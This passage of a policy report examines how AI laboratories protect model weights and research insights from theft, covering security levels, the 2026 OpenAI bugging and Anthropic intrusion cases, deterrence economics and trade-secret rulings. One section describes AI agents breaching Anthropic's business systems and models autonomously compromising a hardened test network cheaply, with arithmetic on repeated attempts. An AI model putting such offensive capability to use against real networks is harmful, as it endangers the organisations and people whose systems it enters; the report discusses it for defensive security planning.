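AI tools can also undermine the division. An internal coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal one team's method to someone on another team who asks an innocent question. ISL2 therefore restricts the use of secret insights as training data. An AI agent that does research across every project would pose the same problem on a larger scale, so a laboratory would have to confine its agents to compartments too.

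### The cost to research at ISL4 and ISL5

At ISL4, security rules begin to affect researchers' private lives. The company would control their international travel, review their social media posts and require them to report certain relationships. They could work remotely only from approved locations, and guards would check them on the way out of secure areas. Compulsory holidays would give colleagues a chance to notice irregularities while someone was away. The company might also plant false information in documents to trace leaks to their source.

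ISL5 goes further and would let staff work on the most protected insights only at approved secure sites. Their travel would be restricted, and they might have living quarters next to the office. They could not work in more than one top compartment, which would be particularly hard on AI researchers because they often combine ideas from different areas. If a rule stopped the work during a technical failure, the company would have to accept the delay.

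Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate what these restrictions would cost or how much they would slow research. The experts mostly agreed that defending against capable states would require strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether the insights were worth the expense. Experts with an intelligence background tended to regard shielded and soundproof rooms as essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

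Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the study is better evidence about threats and defences than about the effect on scientific work. A secure facility that takes several years to build would do little to protect a method that competitors will probably discover within months, but a company might need one if it expects to produce such methods continuously.

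### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

Laboratories cannot safely publish every detail of their defences, so outsiders learn about them partly through incidents. Two incidents in 2026 involved offices and business systems rather than the servers that hold model weights.

According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), the engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder at OpenAI was not authorised to enter the executive conference room, where people regularly discussed proprietary research and product plans. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder around 28 September, two days before staff found it. Although staff found it quickly, it could have recorded many conversations in that time.

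In October a judge ordered the engineer held because he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and the prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

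Guarding against a recorder in a meeting room requires physical defences, such as ISL4's ban on outside devices in secure research areas and its exit checks, because limits on network traffic cannot stop the recording. These defences would protect the room only if the company treated it as a secure area. They would not cover the cars, restaurants and other companies' offices where executives also discuss research.

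The Anthropic incident began with software from another company. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had used it to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also said they had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

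If Anthropic's account is right, its most valuable files stayed out of reach even though outside researchers had entered the company's systems. RAND's advice to centralise and isolate weights is meant to achieve this. Isolation protects know-how less well, because internal messages may contain some of it, but no public evidence shows that the researchers found any secret methods.

Assurances from OpenAI and Anthropic that they lost no weights are useful, but outsiders cannot determine from them which security level a company meets. A company may have avoided a loss because its defences were strong or because nobody had seriously tried to take its weights.

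### Cheaper attacks by AI agents

The security levels assume that a capable attack needs skilled people and a large budget, but that assumption is becoming less safe. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

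The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models carried out original security research to break into it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April.

The result does not show that anyone could steal a leading model's weights for $168, because the conditions favoured the attackers. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A laboratory with an alert security team would be a harder target, and an isolated network would be harder still.

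A small budget no longer implies a weak attacker. An attack by GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an amateur operation, but the scale also takes skill into account, so the attack might belong in a much higher class.

Low costs also let an attacker keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with chance q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

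1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A budget of $10,000 pays for 59 attempts at $168 each. If a well-defended network stopped 98 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the attacker would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since the same defence may stop all of them and repeated failures should alert the security team. But a defence that stops most attacks gives less protection when an attacker can afford dozens.

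Developers can use the same models to test their own security. SL4 already includes automated attempts to steal the company's weights. At $168 a run, a daily attempt would cost about $61,000 a year, much less than the salary of an engineer to fix the flaws it found.

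## Evidence on whether penalties deter, and what they cost research

Research on ordinary crime suggests that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. It is less clear how far this applies to engineers, and studies of trade-secret law mostly measure research spending, patents and job moves rather than theft. The laws also have drawbacks. American companies patented less after their states strengthened trade-secret protection, and a federal campaign against Chinese espionage ended in 2022 after critics accused it of singling out scientists of Chinese descent.

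### Certainty and severity

The standard economic model of crime comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time on something else. The value they expect is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value a person places on a given outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p × f, so raising p by 10 per cent has the same effect as raising f by 10 per cent.

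In Becker's model, whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10 per cent chance of ten years in prison and a 50 per cent chance of two years both average one year, but someone who likes risk would prefer the first and a cautious person the second. Certainty therefore matters more than severity only for people who like risk. Judges and others with court experience already believed that certainty mattered more, and Becker concluded that, if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk.

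Later research supports the judges. Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence*, found that changes in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin discussed five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing.

| Threat | Result |
|---|---|
| Jail for people who did not pay court-ordered fines | Substantial deterrent effect, even when the time in jail was short |
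| Sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | Arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people with two such convictions |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Adult instead of juvenile courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Very small drop in offending, which could be chance |
| Adult instead of juvenile courts, in a national survey of young men | They thought jail for car theft more likely, by 5.2 percentage points, but did not clearly offend less |

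The people who owed fines faced a short but almost certain sentence, while the Californians faced a very long one. Imprisoning the Californians probably cost far more than the resulting reduction in crime was worth. Nagin concluded that lengthening a short sentence can deter, but lengthening a long one achieves little or nothing.

He also argued that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment. People who are arrested can lose their livelihood and the respect of their friends and family before any court reaches a verdict.

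Researchers are less sure about the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranked it second, behind the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its severity. Nagin noted that speed is hard to measure and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because someone who expects to go to prison may prefer to get it over with. If Tyler is right, the almost seven years between Quan Hengdao's email and his sentence in Japan weakened his case's deterrent effect.

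### Do these findings apply to engineers?

None of Nagin's five studies concerns a salaried professional who copies files at work. An engineer may weigh the risks more carefully than a young car thief, since copying can take months, and Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files over almost a year.

Engineers may also respond more strongly to long sentences. Becker noted that a year in prison costs more to someone who could earn more outside. People who have chosen a steady, well-paid career may be risk-averse, and in his model risk-averse people respond more to the severity of punishment than to its certainty.

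On the other hand, engineers have a lot to lose from an arrest alone. Their expected loss is

a × (I + c × T)

where a is the chance of arrest, I the damage that an arrest does to a career, c the chance that prison follows, and T the cost of the prison term. Suppose an arrest costs an engineer six years' pay in lost work, half of those arrested go to prison, and the prison term costs two years' pay. The expected loss is a × (6 + 0.5 × 2), or 7a. If the court doubled the sentence, the loss would rise by only a seventh, to 8a. If the chance of arrest doubled, so would the loss. These figures are invented, and the career damage would be much smaller for an engineer with a job waiting in a country that will not extradite him.

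In a laboratory, the closest equivalent to police presence is probably monitoring that staff know about. This is only an analogy, because the police studies did not cover offices.

Evidence from financial crime is a little closer to the situation of engineers. *The Effect of Labor Mobility on Corporate Innovation* (Chakraverty, Gong and Singh, 2019) cites a study which found that companies' cost of raising money from shareholders did not change when a country passed an insider-trading law and fell only after the first prosecution. The study measured investors' reactions, not the amount of insider trading, but it suggests that people take little notice of an unenforced law. If thieves react similarly, Taiwan's core-technology offences may have begun to deter only after the first indictments in August 2025, and the United Kingdom's offence of stealing trade secrets for a foreign power, with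 no publicly known charge, may have deterred hardly anyone so far.

### How stronger trade-secret laws changed research

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model civil law, at different times from 1981 on, and it strengthened protection more in some states than in others. Researchers can therefore compare companies that gained a lot of protection with those that gained little.

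Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of legal protection and compared it with companies' research spending between 1979 and 1998. Spending rose with protection among larger companies and those in high-tech industries. For the average company, legal protection was associated with 3.2 per cent more research spending in pharmaceuticals and 3.1 per cent more in computers and office equipment, but with no significant change in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery.

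These results fit the idea that companies invest more when they expect to keep what they discover. The results do not show that theft fell, since a company may feel safer simply because it can sue more easily. The law was also civil, so the study cannot show what the threat of prison adds.

The same laws seem to have made companies share less. *Secrecy and Patents* links them to a 38.6 per cent drop in manufacturers' patents after one year. Patenting an invention means publishing it, so a company that can rely on secrecy has less reason to apply. Changes in local industry might have both led states to pass the law and affected patenting. To allow for this, the study used states' adoption of three unrelated uniform laws to predict which states would pass this one.

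Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that the drop was disproportionately large for process patents. Outsiders can often reverse-engineer a product, but they may never see the process used to make it. In the study's simulations, the lost disclosure could considerably harm later inventions that would have built on those processes.

An AI training method is also a process that outsiders rarely see. Laboratories share many of their methods through papers rather than patents, so patent figures may not be a good guide to their behaviour. But stronger protection gives them the same reason to keep a method secret, so they might publish less.

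A later federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, may also have encouraged secrecy. After it passed, more American companies declared that they had trade secrets, with the greatest increase in manufacturing industries that spend heavily on research (Hussinger 2026, *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*). Some of these companies may only have relabelled information they had always kept secret.

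### What East Germany gained from espionage

Studies of American companies provide little evidence of what thieves gain, but the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service provide more. The service's database of scientific and technical information from the West survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989, including material whose theft the victims may never have noticed.

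Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate what the stolen information was worth. They assigned the items to industries by keyword and examined whether East German industries that received more of them caught up faster with West Germany in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimate that without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

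The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson's working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), implied a drop of only about 6 per cent. It also found no sign that the same flow of information had helped 18 Western countries that never received it. An apparent benefit to those countries could have meant that the method was picking up something other than espionage.

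Evaluators at the intelligence service rated only 2.8 per cent of the items they graded as "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The gains were also greater in industries where East Germany was not far behind.

The informants' output was just as uneven. Half delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. American prosecutors could not have tried him if he had diplomatic immunity. When productive informants stopped delivering, the service received less information about their industries, which suggests that it could not quickly replace them. Catching one well-placed spy may therefore prevent many thefts. But West German authorities exposed very few of the industrial informants, and most of those who stopped had probably retired or lost their jobs.

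Espionage seems to have brought East Germany far more than it cost. At the end of the 1980s, the service's yearly budget for operations was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The service valued the benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. Even at four East German marks to one West German mark, the budget was less than a twentieth of the claimed benefits. The service had a reason to exaggerate, and the budget may leave out salaries, but Glitz and Meyersson estimated the benefits to be even higher.

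A state that gains this much can pay its informants well, which raises G in the rule that a thief will try if s × G > p × L. The informant bears most of the risk of prison, but stealing also seems to harm the state by crowding out its own research. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents.

East Germany is an imperfect guide to the present. Its economy was centrally planned, a Western embargo cut it off from advanced technology, and spying methods have since changed. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, BSE Focus' summary of the study, acknowledges these differences but says the findings still matter for countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

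More recent evidence on China is less clear. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of actual or attempted espionage against American companies, 129 of which they attribute to China. In the industries these 129 cases targeted, American exports fell by 60 per cent over ten years, but Chinese exports did not rise overall. Exports are only a rough measure of the benefit, since a country can also use stolen technology at home or in its armed forces.

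Five years after a successful theft, the victim companies' revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than those of similar companies. Failed attempts had no such effect, which supports the view that the theft caused the decline. Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a technology presumably stays valuable for longer. AI methods go out of date quickly, so the theft of a single one may do less damage.

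### Why case counts are a poor measure of theft

It is tempting to judge a law by the number of prosecutions, but that number depends on three things:

cases = thefts × share detected × share prosecuted

A rise in prosecutions alone can't show that espionage is increasing or that a new law is deterring it, because the number of cases also depends on what share of thefts is detected and prosecuted. Suppose a country has 200 thefts in one year, detects 10 per cent of them and prosecutes half of those, which makes ten cases. The next year there are 150 thefts, but companies detect 20 per cent of them and prosecutors pursue two-thirds of those. The number of cases doubles to 20 although theft has fallen by a quarter.

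Counts of civil suits are also hard to interpret. American companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026). More theft could explain the rise, but so could better monitoring or a greater willingness to sue.

Changes in employment law can also affect the number of trade-secret claims, so a fall in claims does not necessarily mean less theft. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a study of state bans on non-compete clauses, found that trade-secret claims eventually fell after a ban, even though people changed jobs more often. It concludes that lawsuits over non-compete clauses and lawsuits over trade secrets tend to rise and fall together, although a decline in suits combining both claims does not explain the drop.

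Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that their 164 cases include only espionage that someone detected and reported. They classify 77 per cent of the attempts as successful, but this is not the success rate of espionage in general, because the sample omits thefts that nobody noticed and failed attempts that companies dealt with quietly.

None of the studies described here directly tests whether an economic-espionage law reduced theft, in Taiwan, South Korea or elsewhere. Taiwan's government has extended its technology list in stages, so a researcher might be able to test this by comparing theft in fields added in December 2024 with theft in fields that remained off the list, before and after the change.

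The difficulty would be measuring theft without relying on prosecutions. Companies' records of suspicious copying would be a better measure, if companies agreed to share them, but a company might monitor its staff more closely after its technology is added to the list, and so record more incidents. The government may also list technologies because thieves are already interested in them, in which case theft could rise after the listing even if the higher penalties deterred some people.

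### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prioritize cases of Chinese economic espionage and other threats to national security. The department had never before directed its national security resources explicitly at a single country. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases under the initiative.

The government had reasons to focus on China. The Chinese state ran programmes to recruit scientists with access to foreign technology, and the FBI warned universities and companies that such programmes "usually involve undisclosed and illegal transfers" of technology or information. Most of the cases that Kao and Tadepalli collected also involve China. But a country's share of known cases depends partly on where investigators look. Kao and Tadepalli cite research in which people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants under the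 Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015. China's growing interest in American technology and closer scrutiny of Chinese defendants could each explain some of that rise.

The initiative went well beyond theft. Prosecutors also charged academics with grant fraud or with failing to disclose ties to China, so they could bring a case without evidence that anyone had transferred technology illegally. Convicting a researcher of hiding a Chinese salary from a funding agency would not show that he stole anything. The total of more than 70 cases is therefore a poor measure of espionage. It also counts charges rather than convictions.

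Civil rights organisations argued that the initiative disproportionately targeted Asian-American scientists. Kao and Tadepalli cite a count by investigative journalists in which 88 per cent of the defendants charged with grant fraud were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove bias, since a programme about undisclosed ties to China would probably find many people with family or professional links there. They also cite two studies of the Economic Espionage Act that found systematic bias against ethnically Chinese defendants.

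Criticism peaked in January 2022, after all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were dismissed. The department ended the initiative the following month. It moved the work into a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Sidley notes, and it still focuses particularly on Chinese espionage.

Mistaken prosecutions can weaken deterrence as well as harming the people involved. If innocent researchers also risk punishment, staying honest offers less protection, and the deterrent effect depends on

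(p − e) × L

where p is the chance that a thief is punished, e the chance that an innocent person is, and L the loss. If p is 30 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the threat is only five-sixths as strong as it would be if the courts never made mistakes.

Even a small risk of prosecution can discourage legitimate work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher thinks that a joint project with a Chinese university carries a 1 per cent risk of a prosecution that would cost ten years' pay. The expected cost is more than a month's pay, and the researcher may drop the project as a result. Critics of the initiative feared this kind of chilling effect on scientific collaboration.

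### Effects on scientists and job moves

Kao and Tadepalli used LinkedIn employment data to look for signs that companies treat Asian staff differently after an espionage case involving China. Five years after a case, the number of non-Asian scientists at the companies concerned had fallen by 30 per cent and the number of Asian scientists by 50 per cent. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

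The cause is also uncertain. Kao and Tadepalli think Asian scientists more likely left for better offers elsewhere than because their employers discriminated against them, since employees' online reviews did not become more negative about how inclusive the companies were. But reviews are an indirect way to detect discrimination, and scientists might leave because they fear investigators even if their employer treats them well. Ethnicity in the data is also inferred from names, and Chinese staff are not separated from other Asians.

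The companies did not seem to withdraw from international research. Their patents were no less likely than before to include inventors in China or elsewhere abroad. This evidence comes from mostly large companies that had been victims of espionage, and it may not apply to university researchers who watched colleagues face charges.

Trade-secret law can also keep people from changing jobs if courts accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure and restrict moves to competitors. Png and Samila found in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility* that engineers and scientists changed employers 15 per cent more often in states whose courts had ruled against the doctrine. Some of the additional people who move might take secrets with them, but most would also bring skills and ideas that their new employers could lawfully use.

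Researchers disagree about how stronger employer rights affect innovation. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (*Trade Secrets and Innovation*, 2017) compared inventors in states that strengthened employers' rights with inventors elsewhere and found that the change harmed innovation, as measured by patents. They expected that inventors who changed jobs less would combine fewer ideas from different companies, but the data did not support this. The results better fit the explanation that inventors who cannot easily change jobs have less reason to impress other employers, so they may put less effort into work that outsiders can see.

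Chakraverty and colleagues also found fewer patents after courts accepted the doctrine, but the patents were worth more, and companies spent more on research. They concluded that companies that worry less about losing staff invest in fewer but more valuable projects. They measured a patent's value by how the company's share price moved when the patent office granted it. Investors may bid up the shares because they expect the company to face less competition, so a higher value does not necessarily mean a better invention.

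## Law and technical security compared by thief and by target

Legal penalties work best on people and companies that a court can reach and that have a lot to lose. Technical defences are the only real protection against state hackers abroad. They also protect model weights better than the law does, because a court cannot undo the copying of a file. Neither the law nor technical defences protect algorithmic insights well.

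Law and technical security also depend on each other. A company with weak security may have no trade secret to defend in court, and a company's monitoring records are often the best evidence against a thief.

### Four thieves and three targets

The table names the more useful tool for each combination and gives the main reason.

| Thief | Model weights | Documents and code | Algorithmic insights |
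|---|---|---|---|
| Employee leaving for a rival | Technology. Few employees need to copy the file, so access limits can stop nearly all of them. | Both. Many employees need to read the files, but logs can show who copied them, and the thief usually stays within a court's reach. | Law, though weakly. Nobody can delete a memory, but a court can forbid its use. |
| Insider recruited by a foreign-backed firm | Technology. The buyer may pay enough to outweigh the risk of prison, and the copy can leave the country before an arrest. | Both. Access limits reduce what the insider can take, and the law works if police act before the insider leaves. | Technology, though weakly. Dividing knowledge limits what one recruit can reveal, while private conversations leave little evidence. |
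| Competitor company | Both. Security can prevent the theft, and a company with customers and assets has much to lose in court. | Law. The files often arrive with a new recruit, and finding them on the company's computers is strong evidence. | Neither works well. The competitor may have had the same idea independently. |
| State hackers abroad | Technology. An arrest is very unlikely, but a developer can isolate the servers. | Technology, though less effectively than for weights, because copies exist in more places. | Technology, though weakly. Hackers can read notes and chats, and an arrest is just as unlikely. |

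These judgements assume a typical case. An employee who plans to join a rival in a country that does not extradite its citizens has less to fear from the law than one who plans to join a rival in the same city.

A Taipei case about ordinary software shows how the law can punish a theft of code that access limits would not have stopped. The head of a software company's account-system team had legitimate access to its source code. When a colleague asked him for a compressed copy, he answered "OK" without asking why, and the colleague passed the file to two former employees who were building their own platform. According to TIPO's digest, the court convicted the team leader in December 2025. He belonged to a chat group that had discussed the new platform, and the judges concluded that he had at least accepted the risk of a leak.

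Foreign-backed firms need not come from a hostile country. As Chang Chung-hsin points out, the two prominent TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese supplier and an American competitor. An AI developer that watches only for Chinese buyers could miss approaches from firms like these.

State hackers are hard for courts to reach, and they can also exploit software flaws that nobody has reported. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that flaws found by developers of hacking tools stay unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A laboratory cannot install fixes for unreported flaws, so it needs barriers that still hold when some of its software fails.

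### Extending the decision rule

This comparison assumes that a thief will try if s × G > p × L, where s is the chance of success, G is the gain, p is the chance of conviction and L is the loss from punishment. Security can lower s, and the law can raise L. For an engineer who would gain $2 million, with s at 0.8 and L at $4 million, deterring the theft requires a 0.4 chance of conviction. Either halving s or doubling L lowers that to 0.2, and doing both lowers it to 0.1.

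Halving s also helps against thieves who try anyway. Out of ten such attempts, eight would succeed when s is 0.8 and four when it is 0.4, whereas a longer prison sentence would not reduce the number that succeed.

Monitoring can both lower s and raise p. Suppose the engineer initially puts p at 0.3. Monitoring stops some copying in progress, which lowers s to 0.65, and identifies more thieves afterwards, which raises p to 0.35.

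| Effect of monitoring | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the theft look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Lower s only | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Higher p only | $1.6 million | $1.4 million | Yes |
| Both | $1.3 million | $1.4 million | No |

Neither effect is enough alone, but together they deter the theft, provided that the engineer knows about the monitoring.

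For state hackers whom nobody can arrest, p × L is close to zero, so on the simple rule they would try whenever they had any chance of success. But an attack also costs money and ties up specialists. If C is that cost, the rule becomes

s × G > p × L + C

When p is zero, the state gives up only if s is below C / G. If a model is worth $100 million to the state and an attack costs $10 million, security has to reduce the chance of success to below 10 per cent. If AI agents cut the cost of the attack to $1 million, the chance would have to be below 1 per cent. Even if the state keeps trying, a lower s means that fewer attacks succeed.

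### Rulings that companies lost through weak security

In both Taiwan and the United States, a company that owns a trade secret has to keep it secret (Law Journal Newsletters, 2023). A confidentiality agreement is often not enough. According to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's summary of a 2014 decision, *2013 Min Ying Su Zi No. 2* (2020), the owner has not taken reasonable measures if everyone can easily reach the information, even if the staff have signed agreements. An owner that controls access and makes its wish for secrecy clear may not need agreements at all.

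In June 2025 the appeal court ruled against a maker of musical-instrument parts because it had not protected its trade secrets, according to TIPO's *營業秘密判決季訊*, a quarterly review of trade-secret rulings. The company had worked out by repeated testing how far certain dimensions could vary, and the court agreed that outsiders could not easily discover two of the values. But its quality-control staff could look at the paper drawings at any time, and it had faxed some drawings to a supplier without a confidentiality agreement.

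Weak security can also block a case with an alleged link to China. A designer of wireless-chip circuits accused its client of giving circuit diagrams to a company in Chengdu. The designer had confidentiality agreements with its staff and the client, but it had not marked the diagrams as confidential, set up authorised accounts and passwords for them, or tracked who used them. A court therefore found its measures inadequate in July 2025.

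Security measures added later may not protect old documents. Taiflex, which makes materials for flexible circuit boards, accused a senior executive of hiding formulas and equipment drawings that colleagues had given him for his work between 1999 and 2001. The company had no complete rules for confidential documents at that time. It introduced the relevant agreements and rules 16 to 22 years later, and these did not identify the papers he had to return. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court dismissed the prosecutors' appeal (*113年度刑智上重訴字第2號*). An AI laboratory that began as an open research group could face a similar problem with its early methods. Listing and labelling them would be safer than relying on a general clause in new contracts.

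The rules also have to cover the routes a thief is likely to use. The Taiwan Intellectual Property Office's *112年營業秘密精選判決彙編* (2024) includes a case that a company lost because its staff rules did not mention private email, cloud storage or personal drives. Linwei Ding put Google's files in a personal cloud account, so an AI developer has good reason to forbid doing so explicitly.

In an American case, *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder sued a former sales executive who had downloaded hundreds of files before he left. The builder limited access to its customer information and kept it on a password-protected system. But it had encouraged him to keep the information on his own phone and laptop, he had refused to sign its confidentiality agreement, and nobody asked him to delete the data when he left. A federal appeals court ruled that the builder had not made reasonable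 efforts to protect the information. The jury in Ding's case was more lenient about Google's broad internal access.

Japanese courts can be just as strict. The lawyer 佐藤安紘 (2026) describes a November 2025 judgment in which the Tokyo District Court refused to protect a shipping company's internal information. The company's work rules imposed a duty of confidentiality, but the company did not manage the information as secret in practice.

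### How much security is enough

Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2019 that a company's security efforts need only be reasonable, not the strictest possible, Mondaq (2019) reports. The company in that case had limited access to 12 people, blocked USB storage and required passwords.

Judges also consider a company's size and resources, but being small does not excuse leaving a secret open to everyone. A firm with 24 employees won even though it had no rule against saving designs to private email or USB sticks. Only the three people in its mechanical design team could open the folder holding them, and even the general manager could not. A cable trader with 13 employees lost because most of them could open the data, even though its system required a password.

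Compartmentalisation can also count in court as a reasonable measure to protect a secret. Known-You Seed, a Taiwanese plant breeder, sells hybrid papaya seed but keeps the two parent varieties secret. It gave each parent to a different farmer, and the farmers did not know which variety they were producing. It also used coded labels, door controls and confidentiality agreements. In September 2025, the court found these measures reasonable.

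In the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *2014 Min Ying Shang Zi No. 5*, a valve manufacturer won partly because it had given a supplier only the data needed for one processing step. An AI developer could likewise give a contractor one component of a training method instead of the whole method. This would limit what the contractor could leak and strengthen the developer's case in court.

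### What security logs can prove

Logs can show that someone opened or copied a file, but they may not show that the person had no right to. Taiwanese courts disagreed about this in two cases over the same compressed file. A sales manager at a materials-testing company had packed customer details, orders and sales reports into it at 5.55 a.m., four days before a planned departure.

In May 2025 the Hsinchu District Court thought a crime very likely because of the time of day, the amount of data and the manager's plan to leave. In December the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court rejected that inference in a civil case. The manager's job required access to such data, and the file was on the desktop of a work laptop, where a successor could easily find it. The company had not shown where the manager's permission ended.

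A maker of display equipment lost a civil case for a similar reason. Two employees had downloaded many files shortly before leaving, but the company had no written rules on what staff at each level could read. An AI laboratory therefore needs records of permissions as well as activity. If its researchers are allowed to browse all projects, even a complete log of their reading may look like normal work.

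Logs cannot show where a thief planned to use the material either. In the May 2025 case, the court convicted the former TSMC manager only of unauthorised copying and rejected the charge of copying TSMC secrets for use in China. He had printed files he did not need for his work and told TSMC he was going to Singapore, but then joined a subsidiary of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The court noted that he had no non-compete agreement and treated the move as his own career choice.

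A company that relies on logs may also have to defend them as a secrecy measure. In a case about the computer maker Inventec, the defence argued that the company's email records helped only after a leak and could not prevent one. In May 2025, the court still found the company's secrecy measures reasonable. Inventec had told employees not to share information with people who did not need it and had put warnings in its emails. The judges also noted that similar companies did no more than trace emails afterwards.

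Company records are particularly useful when a suspect gets rid of equipment. In the Tokyo Electron case, the court said that discarding devices used to copy secrets could amount to destroying evidence, the Taipei Times reported. Because an engineer can replace a phone or laptop, a laboratory should store its logs on servers where the people they cover cannot change them.

### When the new employer has to pay

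Taiwan's rule on company liability gives companies a reason to check what their recruits bring with them. The rule has an exception for companies that did everything possible to prevent the crime, but two courts applied it very differently within six weeks of each other.

In June 2025, the Hsinchu District Court fined iST, a chip-testing company, NT$5 million (about US$160,000). An engineer at iST had used a USB stick to copy another company's secrets onto his work laptop. He then gave an internal presentation in which the words "Phoenix Silicon International Corporation Confidential" appeared repeatedly. The law firm TIPLO (2026) reports that iST did not restrict USB storage on its laptops and had not trained the engineer to avoid using other companies' secrets. The court dismissed his signed confidentiality promises as general declarations that did not actively prevent anything.

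The computer maker Compal had avoided a trade-secret fine that May, although two former Inventec executives had passed on Inventec's secrets after joining Compal. The Taipei District Court required prosecutors to show what Compal had failed to do, and they had not shown it. Compal had required its recruitment agency to remind candidates of their duties, made both men sign agreements, trained them soon after they arrived, and planned security audits. It still had to pay NT$200,000 for copyright infringement, according to TIPLO's *Three former Inventec executives sentenced for trade secrets infringement*.

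In its review, TIPO doubts that Compal should have escaped the trade-secret fine. It notes that one executive sent Inventec's information to others, including Compal managers, soon after he arrived. TIPO prefers the approach of an earlier Taichung ruling, which requires effective precautions. An employer should find out what a recruit did before, check for a non-compete agreement, avoid assigning very similar work immediately and enforce its own information rules.

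A manager can also undo good controls. In a case involving the chipmaker UMC and its American competitor Micron, the trial court found that UMC's general manager had unlocked the USB port on an engineer's laptop, which let the engineer open files taken from Micron. In January 2022, the appeal court set aside that judgment and acquitted one employee but still fined UMC NT$20 million, as TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022) reports.

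According to Chang, prosecutors increasingly examine whether a company has taken specific precautions. For an AI developer, these could include scanning new recruits' uploads for other companies' labels and stopping any presentation that contains them. A fine the size of iST's would have little effect on a leading AI developer, but evidence of poor supervision could damage its reputation with customers and investors.

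### Contracts, monitoring and employees' rights

Employment law supports technical security by letting a company set rules and act when someone breaks them. The rules have to be specific. One Taiwanese employer had an agreement that allowed it to back up and inspect work email, but it had no rule against forwarding that email to a private account. The court found the employer's protection of forwarded messages inadequate.

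A confidentiality clause can also be too broad. Another employer's clause covered all confidential business, technical, financial and customer information, but the company had no system for classifying or labelling it. The court said employees could not know what they had to protect. It found that the information was neither a trade secret nor a commercial secret under Article 317 of the Penal Code, so the backup offence failed too.

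The insight security levels include a measure that could help with this problem. From ISL3 upward, a company would use a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, so a researcher would sign for particular projects. Such an agreement would also help show that the researcher knew the information was secret.

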